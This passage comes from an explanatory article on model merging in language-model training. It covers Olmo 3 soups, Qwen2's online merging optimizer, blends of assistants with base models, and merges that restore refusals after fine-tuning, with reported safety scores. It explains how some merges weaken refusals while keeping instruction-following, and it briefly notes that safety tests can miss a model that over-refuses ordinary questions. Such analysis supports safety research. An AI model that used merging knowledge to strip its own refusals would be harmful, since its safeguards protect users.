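Ettinger and colleagues give both learning rates but not the merging coefficients. Their hyperparameter table for SFT has only the two rates with the words "souped with" between them. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think*, the description that accompanies the download, lists the datasets for each stage of post-training but does not mention that two models were merged. Ai2's nearly identical card for the version after DPO doesn't mention it either. Both cards also list the SFT dataset of the 7-billion-parameter model instead of the version used for the larger model.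 That version has about 14,500 fewer examples because Ai2 had since filtered out answers in which the model identified itself as another company's, along with some irrelevant prompts.

It is less clear whether both parents are public. Ettinger and colleagues describe the release as including every checkpoint, and according to the finished model's card, Ai2 has released intermediate checkpoints, named by step number. But a step number does not identify a learning rate, so the names alone do not show whether the two SFT parents are among them.

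Even if the parent models are missing, recreating them would not be very expensive. Each SFT run took 256 graphics processors about 36 hours, or roughly $18,000 per parent at the $2 per processor-hour that Ai2 uses in its own cost estimate. The new parents would not match the originals exactly, but a researcher with two of them could merge them at any coefficient with little extra computation and test how often each merged model refuses.

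Outsiders have started to use the public recipe to study how a disposition changes during training. A research group re-ran the first 100 steps of this SFT stage with Ai2's data in the original order, saving the model every 25 steps to trace how often it remarks that it may be undergoing a test. The checkpoints are on Hugging Face as cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. They cover about 1% of the training and come from a single run, so they have no bearing on the merge. Fully replicating the released checkpoint would require two complete runs and the missing coefficients.

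### Does merging runs on the same data only reduce noise?

One can reasonably argue that merges of this kind have little effect on a model's values. Runs on the same data share what they learned from it and differ by chance. Averaging their weights keeps what they share and cancels some of the chance differences. If that is right, a soup reflects the dataset better than any single run does, and publishing the data explains a soup better than it explains a model from one lucky seed.

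Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, give this idea a precise form. They are researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and they wanted to know whether a midtraining budget is better spent on one long run or on several runs that start from the same checkpoint. Suppose a developer averages K checkpoints from each of N runs. Near a minimum of the loss, and if the runs are independent and equally variable, the expected loss of the average exceeds the minimum by

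B + V_within / (N × K_eff) + V_between / N.

V_within comes from the jitter of the weights along a single run, and V_between from lasting differences between runs. K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints per run, which is usually smaller than K because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. B is an offset that remains even when more checkpoints or runs of the same kind are averaged. By this formula, Olmo 3's soup of two midtraining runs halves the contribution of lasting differences between runs. The average of three checkpoints from the long-document run reduces jitter but keeps everything peculiar to that run.

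Huang and colleagues also have experimental results that favour the objection. Using Ling-3.0-Tiny, a 7.9-billion-parameter model, they merged only runs whose training loss stayed within 1% of the baseline's. The merged model averaged 68.96 across their tests with equal coefficients, and between 68.80 and 68.89 with three other weightings of the same checkpoints. The results for the Tülu 3 seeds at 8 billion parameters are similarly unremarkable. For general ability, merging well-matched runs on the same data looks like noise reduction, and the exact coefficients hardly matter.

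The argument is weaker for dispositions, because the curvature correction applies to these merges too. Near a minimum, cancelling noise in the weights lowers the expected loss, but it can raise or lower the refusal rate, so soups may refuse systematically more or less often than the runs they come from. By the same approximation, averaging two independent runs already produces half the shift that averaging very many would.

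Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all runs respond to a borderline request with refusal log-odds of 0 and the other half with log-odds of 4. A single run then refuses either 50% or 98% of the time, and the mean over runs is 74%. If averaging weights also averages log-odds, a soup of many runs has log-odds of 2 and refuses 88% of the time. The soup is more predictable than a single run, consistent with the objection, but it is also more cautious than the average run. If the log-odds were 0 and −4 instead, the soup would be more compliant than the average run, so on requests like these a soup exaggerates whichever way the runs lean.

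Developers choose the learning rate deliberately, so a difference in learning rate isn't noise. A higher rate generally moves the weights further from where they started. The two parents of Olmo 3 Think were trained at different learning rates, and the unpublished coefficient determines how much each contributes to the merged model. In the formula from *Trajectory Soup*, such differences are part of the offset B, which depends on the runs being merged.

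Developers also choose which runs to average, whereas the objection assumes they use whatever runs they have. The best Tülu 3 soup at 70 billion parameters combined two seeds and left out the default, although the default had performed better than one of them. When developers select runs by score, the soup no longer represents the typical outcome of training on the data.

Evidence also suggests that runs on the same data end up in different places and stay there. Huang and colleagues trained five runs with small changes in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimizer. They smoothed each run by averaging its own checkpoints, then compared the main directions in which the runs' weights were moving. The directions overlapped only weakly, and pairs that overlapped less gained more from merging (a correlation of −0.80). This fits the idea that averaging cancels independent errors,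 but the study did not test whether the pairs that gained most differed in anything besides errors. That is worth checking because Juneja and colleagues' text classifiers learned different strategies from identical data.

### How much safety can vary when the data stays the same

The objection therefore depends on how much refusals and similar traits vary from run to run. Ai2's two reports do not give the figures needed to settle this. The Tülu 3 report gives only the overall average for its seeds. The Olmo 3 report gives a safety score of 64.8 for the merged SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, but none for its two parents. Neither report compares a soup with its parents on refusals, flattery or harmful advice.

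Ai2 does report the effect of the length of training, another choice that the data does not record. The first release of Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps of reinforcement learning and scored 68.8 on safety. Ai2 then continued the same run to 2,300 steps, making more passes over the same dataset, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 83.6.

That is a rise of nearly 15 points from the same published data. For comparison, removing all the safety examples from Tülu 3's SFT data lowered the score by 18 points. Ettinger and colleagues discuss how longer training improved mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and lowered the score on a test of chat quality by five points, but they do not comment on the change in safety. Random variation in the tests is unlikely to explain the rise. They ran their tests three times on each of 14 models, and the least stable test they list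 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Safety is not on that list, but it would have to be about ten times noisier than that test to account for the rise.

This comparison is limited because training for more steps increases exposure to the data, which is a bigger intervention than a new seed or a merge. The two safety scores also give little information about which requests the model began to treat differently. Still, the comparison shows that models trained on the same dataset can have very different levels of measured safety. DPO, by contrast, moved the merged SFT checkpoint's score by only half a point, so any effect the merge had on average safety probably persisted through DPO mostly unchanged.

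### Do midtraining merges still matter after fine-tuning?

The midtraining soup is further from the finished assistant. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning come after it and could in principle erase its effect. Huang and colleagues tested this for SFT. They made five merged models in different ways, gave them all the same SFT, and measured average ability before and after. In the table, "split budget" means that the runs together used as many tokens as one long run, and "full length" means that each run was as long as the single one.

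| Midtraining merge | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoints of several runs, split budget | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Final checkpoints of several runs, full length | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Best checkpoints of several runs, split budget | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Best checkpoints of several runs, full length | 68.96 | 61.52 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, and the gap between first and last barely shrank. Five models in random order would match a given ranking once in 120 times, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But neighbouring merges differ by only 0.06 to 0.16 points after SFT. In the smaller Tülu 3 model, five seeds of the same SFT stage were 0.3 points apart. If the spread is similar here, repeating the experiment could change the order.

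The ranking also held only for the average. The merge that scored highest on professional knowledge before SFT scored lowest on knowledge afterwards, and the merge that was worst at code became the second best. Huang and colleagues used different tests before and after SFT, which may explain part of this. But a disposition is more like one of these skills than like the average, and they did not test safety or values in this comparison.

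SFT also trains refusals much more directly than general ability. About 86,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples, nearly 4%, come from collections of safety prompts. A difference in caution between two midtraining runs would have to persist through all of them, then through DPO and reinforcement learning, so it seems more likely to fade than a difference in mathematics. Repeating the experiment with a refusal test and several SFT seeds for each merge would show whether it does.

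## Qwen2 and averaging an aligned model with an earlier version of itself

Ai2's soups combine runs that branched off from the same checkpoint. A developer can also combine a model with an earlier version of itself, usually to recover something that later training damaged. For instance, preference training can make a model worse at coding or mathematics even as people like its answers more. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The Chinese company Alibaba used a form of merging to limit it in Qwen2, a family of downloadable models with up to 72 billion parameters.

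*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions merging in one sentence. After SFT on more than 500,000 examples, Alibaba ran DPO in two stages. The first stage used a fixed set of answer pairs. In the second, Alibaba sampled several answers to each prompt from the current model and paired the ones a reward model rated best and worst. The report states that Alibaba used an "Online Merging Optimizer" to reduce the alignment tax, and cites the paper that introduced it. The report does not specify the variant, the settings, or whether the optimizer ran in both stages and for every model size. The sentence concerns only Qwen2, so it is not evidence of how Alibaba trained later Qwen models.

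### How the Online Merging Optimizer works

An optimizer is the procedure that turns the training signal into changes to the weights. The cited paper, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its starting point was an ordinary merge. When the researchers averaged a preference-trained model with the SFT model it came from, the result usually kept more of the SFT model's abilities but lost some of what preference training had gained. A single merge can only pick a point between two finished models, so they tried merging a little at every training step:

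1. Before preference training starts, calculate the SFT model's task vector τ, relative to the base model. It stays fixed from then on.
2. At each step, calculate the usual update Δθ from the preference data.
3. Keep only a share p of the entries in Δθ and in τ, and set the others to zero.
4. Combine what remains of the two, giving τ a small weight α, and add the result to the current weights.

In the OnDARE variant, a step is therefore

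θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α)F(Δθ) + αF(τ),

where F keeps each entry with probability p, chosen at random. The OnTIES variant keeps the largest entries instead. Where the two weighted changes have opposite signs, OnDARE adds them together, while OnTIES, like TIES, drops the smaller one. Neither variant scales up the surviving entries, as the original DARE does, because Lu and colleagues found that this made repeated steps unstable.

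The optimizer pushes the weights further in the direction that SFT took, not back towards an earlier version as its name might suggest. This is because preference training starts from the SFT model, and the optimizer adds more of τ, which points from the base model to the SFT model. Qwen2's SFT data included safety examples, so τ contains whatever caution the model learned from them, along with its coding and mathematics skills, and the optimizer can't add one without the others.

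At the best α for general ability, 5 × 10⁻⁷, the formula would add at most 0.05% of τ over 1,000 steps. Yet when Lu and colleagues varied α between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the average ability score ranged from 7.4 to 41.8. It is hard to see from the formula why such small additions would have such large effects, so the code may apply some scaling that the formula omits.

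The choice of α also affects what the model is good at. The setting with the highest ability score, 41.8, scored 4.66 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten. Another setting raised the MT-Bench score to 4.85 but lowered the ability score to 39.2. Alibaba has to choose both α and p, and the Qwen2 report doesn't give either value.

### What the optimizer achieved

Lu and colleagues trained three models on about 61,000 answer pairs ranked by GPT-4. They compared their optimizer with AdamW, the standard optimizer, and with AdamW followed by a single average with the starting model. The table gives the results for the two larger models. "Ability" is the mean score over seven categories, such as mathematics, coding and knowledge. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a second test in which GPT-4 judges answer quality.

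| Model and training | Ability | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, before preference training | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AdamW | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AdamW and one average | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, OnTIES | 58.9 | 7.10 | 12.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, before preference training | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdamW | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.1 |
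| Llama-3-8B, AdamW and one average | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, OnTIES | 58.0 | 8.20 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.7 |

OnDARE beat AdamW by small margins on all three measures for both models. Its gains in ability were 1.1 and 1.3 points, but they shrink to about 0.5 each without the category that checks whether a model slips into another language.

There was also little alignment tax to remove. Ordinary preference training slightly raised average ability in both models and reduced only particular skills. In Qwen1.5-7B, for example, the coding score fell from 23.0 to 22.1.

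Some of the benefit may not come from merging. When α is zero, OnDARE just discards a random part of each update, much like an older method, ChildTuning. On Llama-3-8B, ChildTuning alone gained 1.04 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 1.57 for OnDARE, but it added only 0.2 points of ability.

None of these tests measures refusals or harmful answers, so the optimizer's effect on a model's values is unknown, including its direction. The largest model in the paper is also only one-ninth the size of the largest Qwen2. Measuring the effect on Qwen2 would require a second training run with a standard optimizer and the same data. Publishing a list of parent models would not help much, because the merge happens inside the training run and doesn't use a second finished model.

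### Blending an assistant with its base model

Researchers have measured more kinds of behaviour in a simpler merge, which averages a finished assistant with its base model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this with public models from Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. These are research merges that no company has released as products. The coefficient λ is the assistant's share of the average, so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the assistant.

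They wanted to repair the assistants' calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma-3 base models had an average confidence of about 40% in their answers. After post-training, it exceeded 90%, although their accuracy had hardly changed. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

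The table shows part of their results for two models. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests instruction following. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, but higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

| Model and λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
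| Gemma-3-12B, 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 (base) | 43.6 | 0.063 | 29.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.148 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7 | 45.8 | 0.192 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
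| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.277 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 (assistant) | 43.1 | 0.451 | 71.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

At λ = 0.5, both merged models answered more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either parent, and their calibration error was at most half the assistant's. Hu and colleagues call such merges "sweet spots" and suggest 0.5 as a reasonable default. But the same merges were much worse than the assistant at following instructions. Mixing in just 10% of the base model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 73.0 to 39.2.

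The ToxiGen scores changed far more abruptly than calibration did. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 removed about two thirds of the difference between the assistant and its base model in Gemma, and all of it in Qwen. Gemma is the more worrying case, because at λ = 0.9 its accuracy and calibration were better than the assistant's and its IFEval score was only a point lower. A developer looking at those three measures would probably approve the merge without noticing the drop in safety.

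The practical meaning of that drop is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxicity in generated text, but its makers built it for detecting hate speech. The Gemma base model and the merges with λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all scored exactly 43.2, as one would expect if the models had to label statements as hateful or harmless and gave nearly all of them the same label. In that case, the drop would partly reflect a weaker ability to recognise hateful statements, and the merged models might not be any more likely to write them.

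The WMDP scores changed little, by less than three points for Gemma and about four for Qwen. This is only partly reassuring, because WMDP tests what a model knows, and post-training mainly changes what a model is willing to say. A model can lose all its refusals and still get the same WMDP score.

### Is a merge always at least as safe as the base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging carries little risk because the base model is a "Safety Floor". They say that the base model is already public, so a merge adds no new danger, and that any merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

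They assume the second part of this argument, but their results do not support it. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. All nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored higher than their base models on WMDP. These differences are small and some may be noise, but they go against a claim that is supposed to hold for every merge.

There is also a general reason to doubt it. A model is useful to someone with harmful aims only if it complies with harmful requests and does so competently. An assistant follows instructions well but often refuses harmful ones. Merging it with a base model, which seldom refuses but follows instructions badly, could reduce the refusals while keeping most of the competence, and the result would be more dangerous than either parent. Gemma at λ = 0.9 scored 76 on IFEval, against 19 for the base model, so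 it kept most of the assistant's ability to follow instructions. The study did not test harmful requests, so whether the merged model still refused them is unknown.

The first part of the argument is stronger. Anyone can download both Gemma models and merge them, or fine-tune the refusals away, so a paper about merging adds little to what a determined person can already do. But this doesn't apply to a company that merges its models before releasing them, because its customers would otherwise have received the unmerged assistant. All 18 merges in the study were less safe than the unmerged assistant on both ToxiGen and WMDP. Hu and colleagues do advise thorough safety testing before anyone deploys such a merge.

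### Stacking layers instead of averaging them

An overconfident model tends to give much the same answer each time, and post-training generally makes answers better but less varied. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) tried to recover some variety with another kind of merge. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they built new models from the first i layers of an assistant and the remaining layers of its base model. Each weight is copied unchanged from one of the two models, so nothing is averaged.

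They used the versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters, which have 32 and 28 layers, and tried every possible value of i. For each of 500 prompts in four tasks, including translation and story writing, a model wrote ten answers. They measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning.

Variety of meaning generally moved from the base model's level towards the assistant's as i increased. Wording was often more varied than in either parent. With Llama 2, this happened at 25 of the 31 possible split points for stories, but at only two for dialogue. Reversing the order, with the base model's layers first, made the wording even less varied than the assistant's at some split points. So a recipe of "half the layers from each model" is incomplete without the order of the layers.

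The researchers gave the assistants plain text without a chat template, which is unusual and probably explains why the Qwen2.5 assistant did worse than its base model at both translation and summarization. The results are therefore weak evidence of how such merges would behave in a chat.

Sumita and colleagues warn that their merges may lose some of the assistant's safety because the last layers come from the base model, but they did not test this. The number of aligned layers may also be a poor guide to safety, given the uneven results in *Localizing Safety Alignment*.

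### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Merging a model with an earlier version of itself can also make it safer, if the earlier version had already gone through safety training. This is useful because fine-tuning an assistant for a special purpose often weakens its refusals, even when the new training data is harmless.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* tests the simplest repair, which is to average each fine-tuned model with the original assistant. The researchers fine-tuned three assistants for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use, with up to 9,000 training examples per task. To measure safety, they sent the models two sets of harmful instructions and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on one set, HEx-PHI, which has 330 instructions in categories such as malware and fraud. Before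 fine-tuning, the figure was 1.2% for Llama-3-8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, merged | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Coding | 11.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Merging reduced harmful answers most where fine-tuning had increased them most. After medical training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to more than a third of the instructions, and merging cut this to 4%. On the other set, AdvBench, the rate fell from 30.1% to 0.3%. The merged model was also slightly better at the medical task. For Qwen2.5-7B, merging helped noticeably only after reasoning training, and after tool-use training the merged model did slightly worse.

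The researchers chose λ by the score on the new task, without looking at safety. In the medical results for Llama, the models merged by plain averaging and by SLERP had nearly the same task score, 0.574 and 0.579, but 4.1% of the first model's answers were harmful and 24.3% of the second's. The more likely explanation is that the two models used different values of λ, because SLERP and plain averaging nearly coincide after such light fine-tuning. If so, a choice of λ that made almost no difference to the task score changed the rate of harmful answers sixfold.

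### SafeMERGE

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only the layers that seem to need it. It works with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold everything a fine-tuning run has changed, and has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the assistant for the new task, which gives a task adapter.
2. Train a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The researchers tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest version.
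3. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the assistant's to find the directions in which alignment changed that layer. Then calculate how closely the task adapter's changes follow those directions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
4. Where the match falls below a threshold τ, replace the task adapter's layer with a weighted average of the two adapters. Leave the other layers alone. (This τ is a single number and has nothing to do with task vectors.)

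The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the task adapter typically had 70% to 80% of the weight. The next table shows the results, as percentages, after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harmful answers are responses to DirectHarm, a collection of dangerous requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Mathematics: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
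|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four models ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning, which a merge with the original assistant would be unlikely to achieve. The extra safety presumably comes from the second adapter, which learned from safety data that the original assistant had never seen, so SafeMERGE adds new safety training as well as restoring the old. Someone with only the mathematics data would not know that the safety data had influenced the model.

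The merging method made a large difference. When Djuhera and colleagues merged the same parent adapters for Qwen2.5-7B with TIES instead of a weighted average, harmful answers rose from 10.1% to 15.5% and the mathematics score dropped from 78.4 to 56.7.

They also tested merging the whole fine-tuned model with the original assistant, based on the pre- and post-tuning study. This merge did worse than SafeMERGE on both safety and mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, 17.7% of answers were harmful and the mathematics score was 65.7. But this may not be a fair test of the simpler method, because their formula adds half of the assistant's weights to the fine-tuned model's full weights, whereas the original study averaged the two. Followed literally, the formula would make every weight about 50% too large.

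Both studies used direct requests and left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Their safety scores also count only harmful answers, so a model that had become too cautious would score well. The ability tests would detect a model that refused nearly everything, but not one that had started to decline ordinary questions about medicines or computer security. To check for this, the researchers would need to test the merged models on harmless requests that sound dangerous and compare their refusals with the original assistant's.

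## What other technical reports of 2025 and 2026 say about merging

The merges covered so far come mainly from Meta, Ai2 and Alibaba. Five technical reports from 2026 describe merges by other developers. Two of them concern merging during pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) covers a 120-billion-parameter model from the American chip company, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) covers a 688-billion-parameter model from the South Korean telecoms company.

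The other three reports describe merges during post-training, which bear more directly on an assistant's values. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla et al., 2026) presents a 16-billion-parameter model from the Italian company Engineering Group. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) presents a small model that does little besides mathematics. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) introduces Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work.

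The table lists these five alongside the four model families from the earlier sections. It covers only the merges discussed here, and a developer may have made others. "Not listed" means the developer's list of released items does not include the parents.

| Model | Stage of the merge | Parents named | Coefficients given | Parents released | Behaviour or safety compared before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
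| A.X K2 | End of pretraining | Yes | Formula named | Not listed | No scores |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Pretraining | By time window | Formula named | Not listed | Ability only |
| Olmo 3 32B | Midtraining, long documents, SFT | Yes | Not for SFT | Unclear for SFT | Ability only |
| Llama 3 | Pretraining, reward model, SFT, DPO | No | No | Not identified | No |
| Tülu 3 | SFT (tested, not used) | Yes | No | One of two at each size | Overall average only |
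| Qwen2 | Within DPO | By method only | No | Not applicable | No |
| EngGPT2 | After preference training | In part | "Low" and equal | Not listed | No scores |
| Limite 1B | Between post-training stages | Yes | For one soup of three | Not listed | No separate scores |
| Occamy-1.0 | Before the last reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, equal | Not listed | Ability only |

Developers usually identify the parent models, at least roughly, but are vaguer about the merge coefficients. The last column has the most gaps, and none of the nine comparisons gives separate scores for refusals, flattery or harmful answers before and after a merge.

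### How common is merging?

That can't be determined from these nine models, because the table includes only models whose developers mention merging. All nine are also models whose weights anyone can download, and the most capable commercial models are not among them.

The sample shows that more than one kind of developer uses merging. The models range from one billion to 688 billion parameters, and the merges occur at nearly every stage of training. NVIDIA also cites gains from merging at another developer, the Ling Team, and Engineering Group modelled its soups on SmolLM3, an earlier open model.

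If a report does not mention merging, the model may or may not have been merged. Even Meta's disclosure was only one sentence, which would have been easy to leave out.

### Two pretraining merges with similar formulas

NVIDIA used merging first of all to measure a model's progress during training. While the learning rate is high, a model's scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so developers usually measure its quality by branching off a separate run in which the learning rate falls. Averaging recent checkpoints gives a similar estimate without the extra run. NVIDIA estimates that this could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the total, on a schedule like its own.

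NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate stayed constant, the best of these three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across twelve ability tests. The advantage shrank once the learning rate began to fall, and the scores were nearly equal by the end of pretraining. NVIDIA still chose a merge as the base model for post-training, spanning 500 billion tokens, or about 20 checkpoints.

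SK Telecom merged over a much shorter stretch of training, averaging the last six checkpoints, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart. It reports that such merges were consistently stronger than any single checkpoint, but gives no figures.

Both companies name a weighting formula, "minus-sqrt" at NVIDIA and "1 − √" at SK Telecom. The two look like the same recipe but may not be. Number six checkpoints from θ₀, the oldest, to θ₅, the newest, with weights c₀ to c₅ that add up to 1. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus the change Δᵢ made in between, so the average can also be written as

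θ_avg = θ₀ + s₁Δ₁ + … + s₅Δ₅, where sᵢ = cᵢ + … + c₅.

Here sᵢ is the share of change i that survives in the average. The WSM method, which both companies draw on, is meant to imitate a falling learning rate. To do that, these shares should fall along the curve 1 − √(i/6). Because the curve drops most steeply at its start, the oldest checkpoint gets 41% of the weight and the newest only 9%.

But SK Telecom writes that its scheme gives more weight to recent checkpoints. That fits a different reading, in which the weights themselves follow the curve back from the newest checkpoint, so the newest gets 39% and the oldest 3%. NVIDIA describes its own weighting as emulating a decay, which suggests the first reading. If so, two recipes with nearly the same name weight the checkpoints in opposite order.

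For SK Telecom the difference probably matters little, because its window covers only 8 billion tokens and *QAM* found that coefficients have small effects over short windows. NVIDIA's window is more than sixty times as long, so anyone trying to rebuild that merge would need the actual coefficients.

Later safety training may erase any effect of the merge on the assistant's values, as it may with Olmo 3's midtraining soup. After merging, SK Telecom trained the model on about nine million SFT examples, about 83,000 of them on safety, and then used reinforcement learning with safety as one of its goals.

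### EngGPT2 and its thousands of possible soups

Engineering Group merged after most of this training, so its merge had a more direct route to the finished assistant. The company first ran SFT, then trained on pairs of answers with APO, a variant of DPO. It saved 16 checkpoints during the second stage, 100 steps apart. Each candidate soup combined the SFT model with between two and six of these checkpoints, under one of four weighting schemes:

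- small, equal weights for the later checkpoints, so that the SFT model dominates
- larger equal weights for the later checkpoints
- weights that increase over the course of the run
- weights that decrease over the course of the run

Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that the soups scored similarly, but one from the first group did slightly but consistently better and became the final model.

This is more than most developers disclose, but it is not enough to reconstruct the recipe. There are 14,876 ways to pick two to six checkpoints from 16, and "small, equal weights" could describe a merge of any of these combinations. Ciarfaglia and colleagues write that the tests showed how merging affected "overall alignment robustness", but they give no scores for the candidates and do not define the phrase.

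The balance between the two stages could matter for values because their training data had different sources. The SFT data included examples that Engineering Group built to teach its own policies on safety, fairness and behaviour. For the preference pairs, Engineering Group took prompts from the SFT data and had Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B answer them. Presumably the larger model's answer was preferred. If so, preference training made EngGPT2 more like Qwen3-32B, including in how it handles borderline requests, and the merge coefficients determined how much more. A low weight for the later checkpoints would have kept EngGPT2 closer to Engineering Group's own policies.

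The published scores do not separate the effect of the merge from that of the training before it. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, rose from 53 after SFT to 70 after the preference stage. They give the same figures for the preference stage as for the finished model, which is the soup, so the 17-point gain seems to reflect preference training and merging together. The gain is surprisingly large for a soup in which the SFT model dominates, and a score for the last unmerged checkpoint would help explain it.

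### Limite 1B: keeping part of each training stage

Limite 1B went through three soups in post-training. The first was an equal average of the last five checkpoints from a stage in which the model learned to imitate a larger one. The other two alternated with SFT:

1. After its second run of reinforcement learning, the model went through a short SFT stage on harder problems.
2. The developers averaged the result with the model from before that stage.
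3. They ran a second SFT stage, starting from this soup.
4. They averaged the result with the first soup, and started the last run of reinforcement learning from there.

Prignano and colleagues explain that SFT taught the model new things but also disrupted the way of answering it had learned through reinforcement learning. Averaging was a compromise between gaining the new learning and keeping the earlier way of answering.

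With equal shares, the effect is easy to work out. Call the model before the first SFT stage R, and the changes made by the two stages Δ₁ and Δ₂. The first soup is R + ½Δ₁. The second stage adds Δ₂ to that, and the second soup keeps half of the addition:

R + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂.

So the model keeps half of the change each SFT stage made to its weights. Someone who had both datasets and knew how long the model trained on them would overestimate their influence unless they also knew about the soups. This has little to do with values in a mathematics model, but the same procedure would work for an SFT stage that teaches refusals.

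Scores rose considerably over these steps, for example by 9 points on the HMMT February 2025 contest. But Prignano and colleagues report only the combined change across both SFT stages and both soups, and they allowed longer answers in the second measurement, so the soups' own contribution is unknown.

They did compare a soup with its parents in a side experiment, though the released Limite does not descend from this soup. They trained three copies of the base model on the same 6 billion tokens with different seeds and learning rates, then averaged them equally. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, with and without a marker at the end of the prompt that tells the model to start reasoning.

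| Model | Without the marker | With the marker | Effect of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8 | 59.2 | −2.6 |
| Run A | 67.4 | 73.0 | +5.6 |
| Run B | 66.2 | 74.6 | +8.4 |
| Run C | 64.0 | 71.6 | +7.6 |
| Soup of all three | 68.4 | 80.2 | +11.8 |

The last column is the most interesting because a stronger response to a cue is closer to a habit than to a skill. The soup responded to the marker more strongly than any of its parents did. Each model answered each of the 500 problems once, so a difference of a few points could be chance, and the result needs repeating. If it holds, merging can push a behaviour beyond the range of the parents, even when all the models come from the same training data.

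On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the soup did worse than the base model, solving 63% without the marker compared with 81%. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in the prompt were a poor fit for the test and that the soup was more sensitive to this.

### Occamy-1.0: averaging two models that learned different habits

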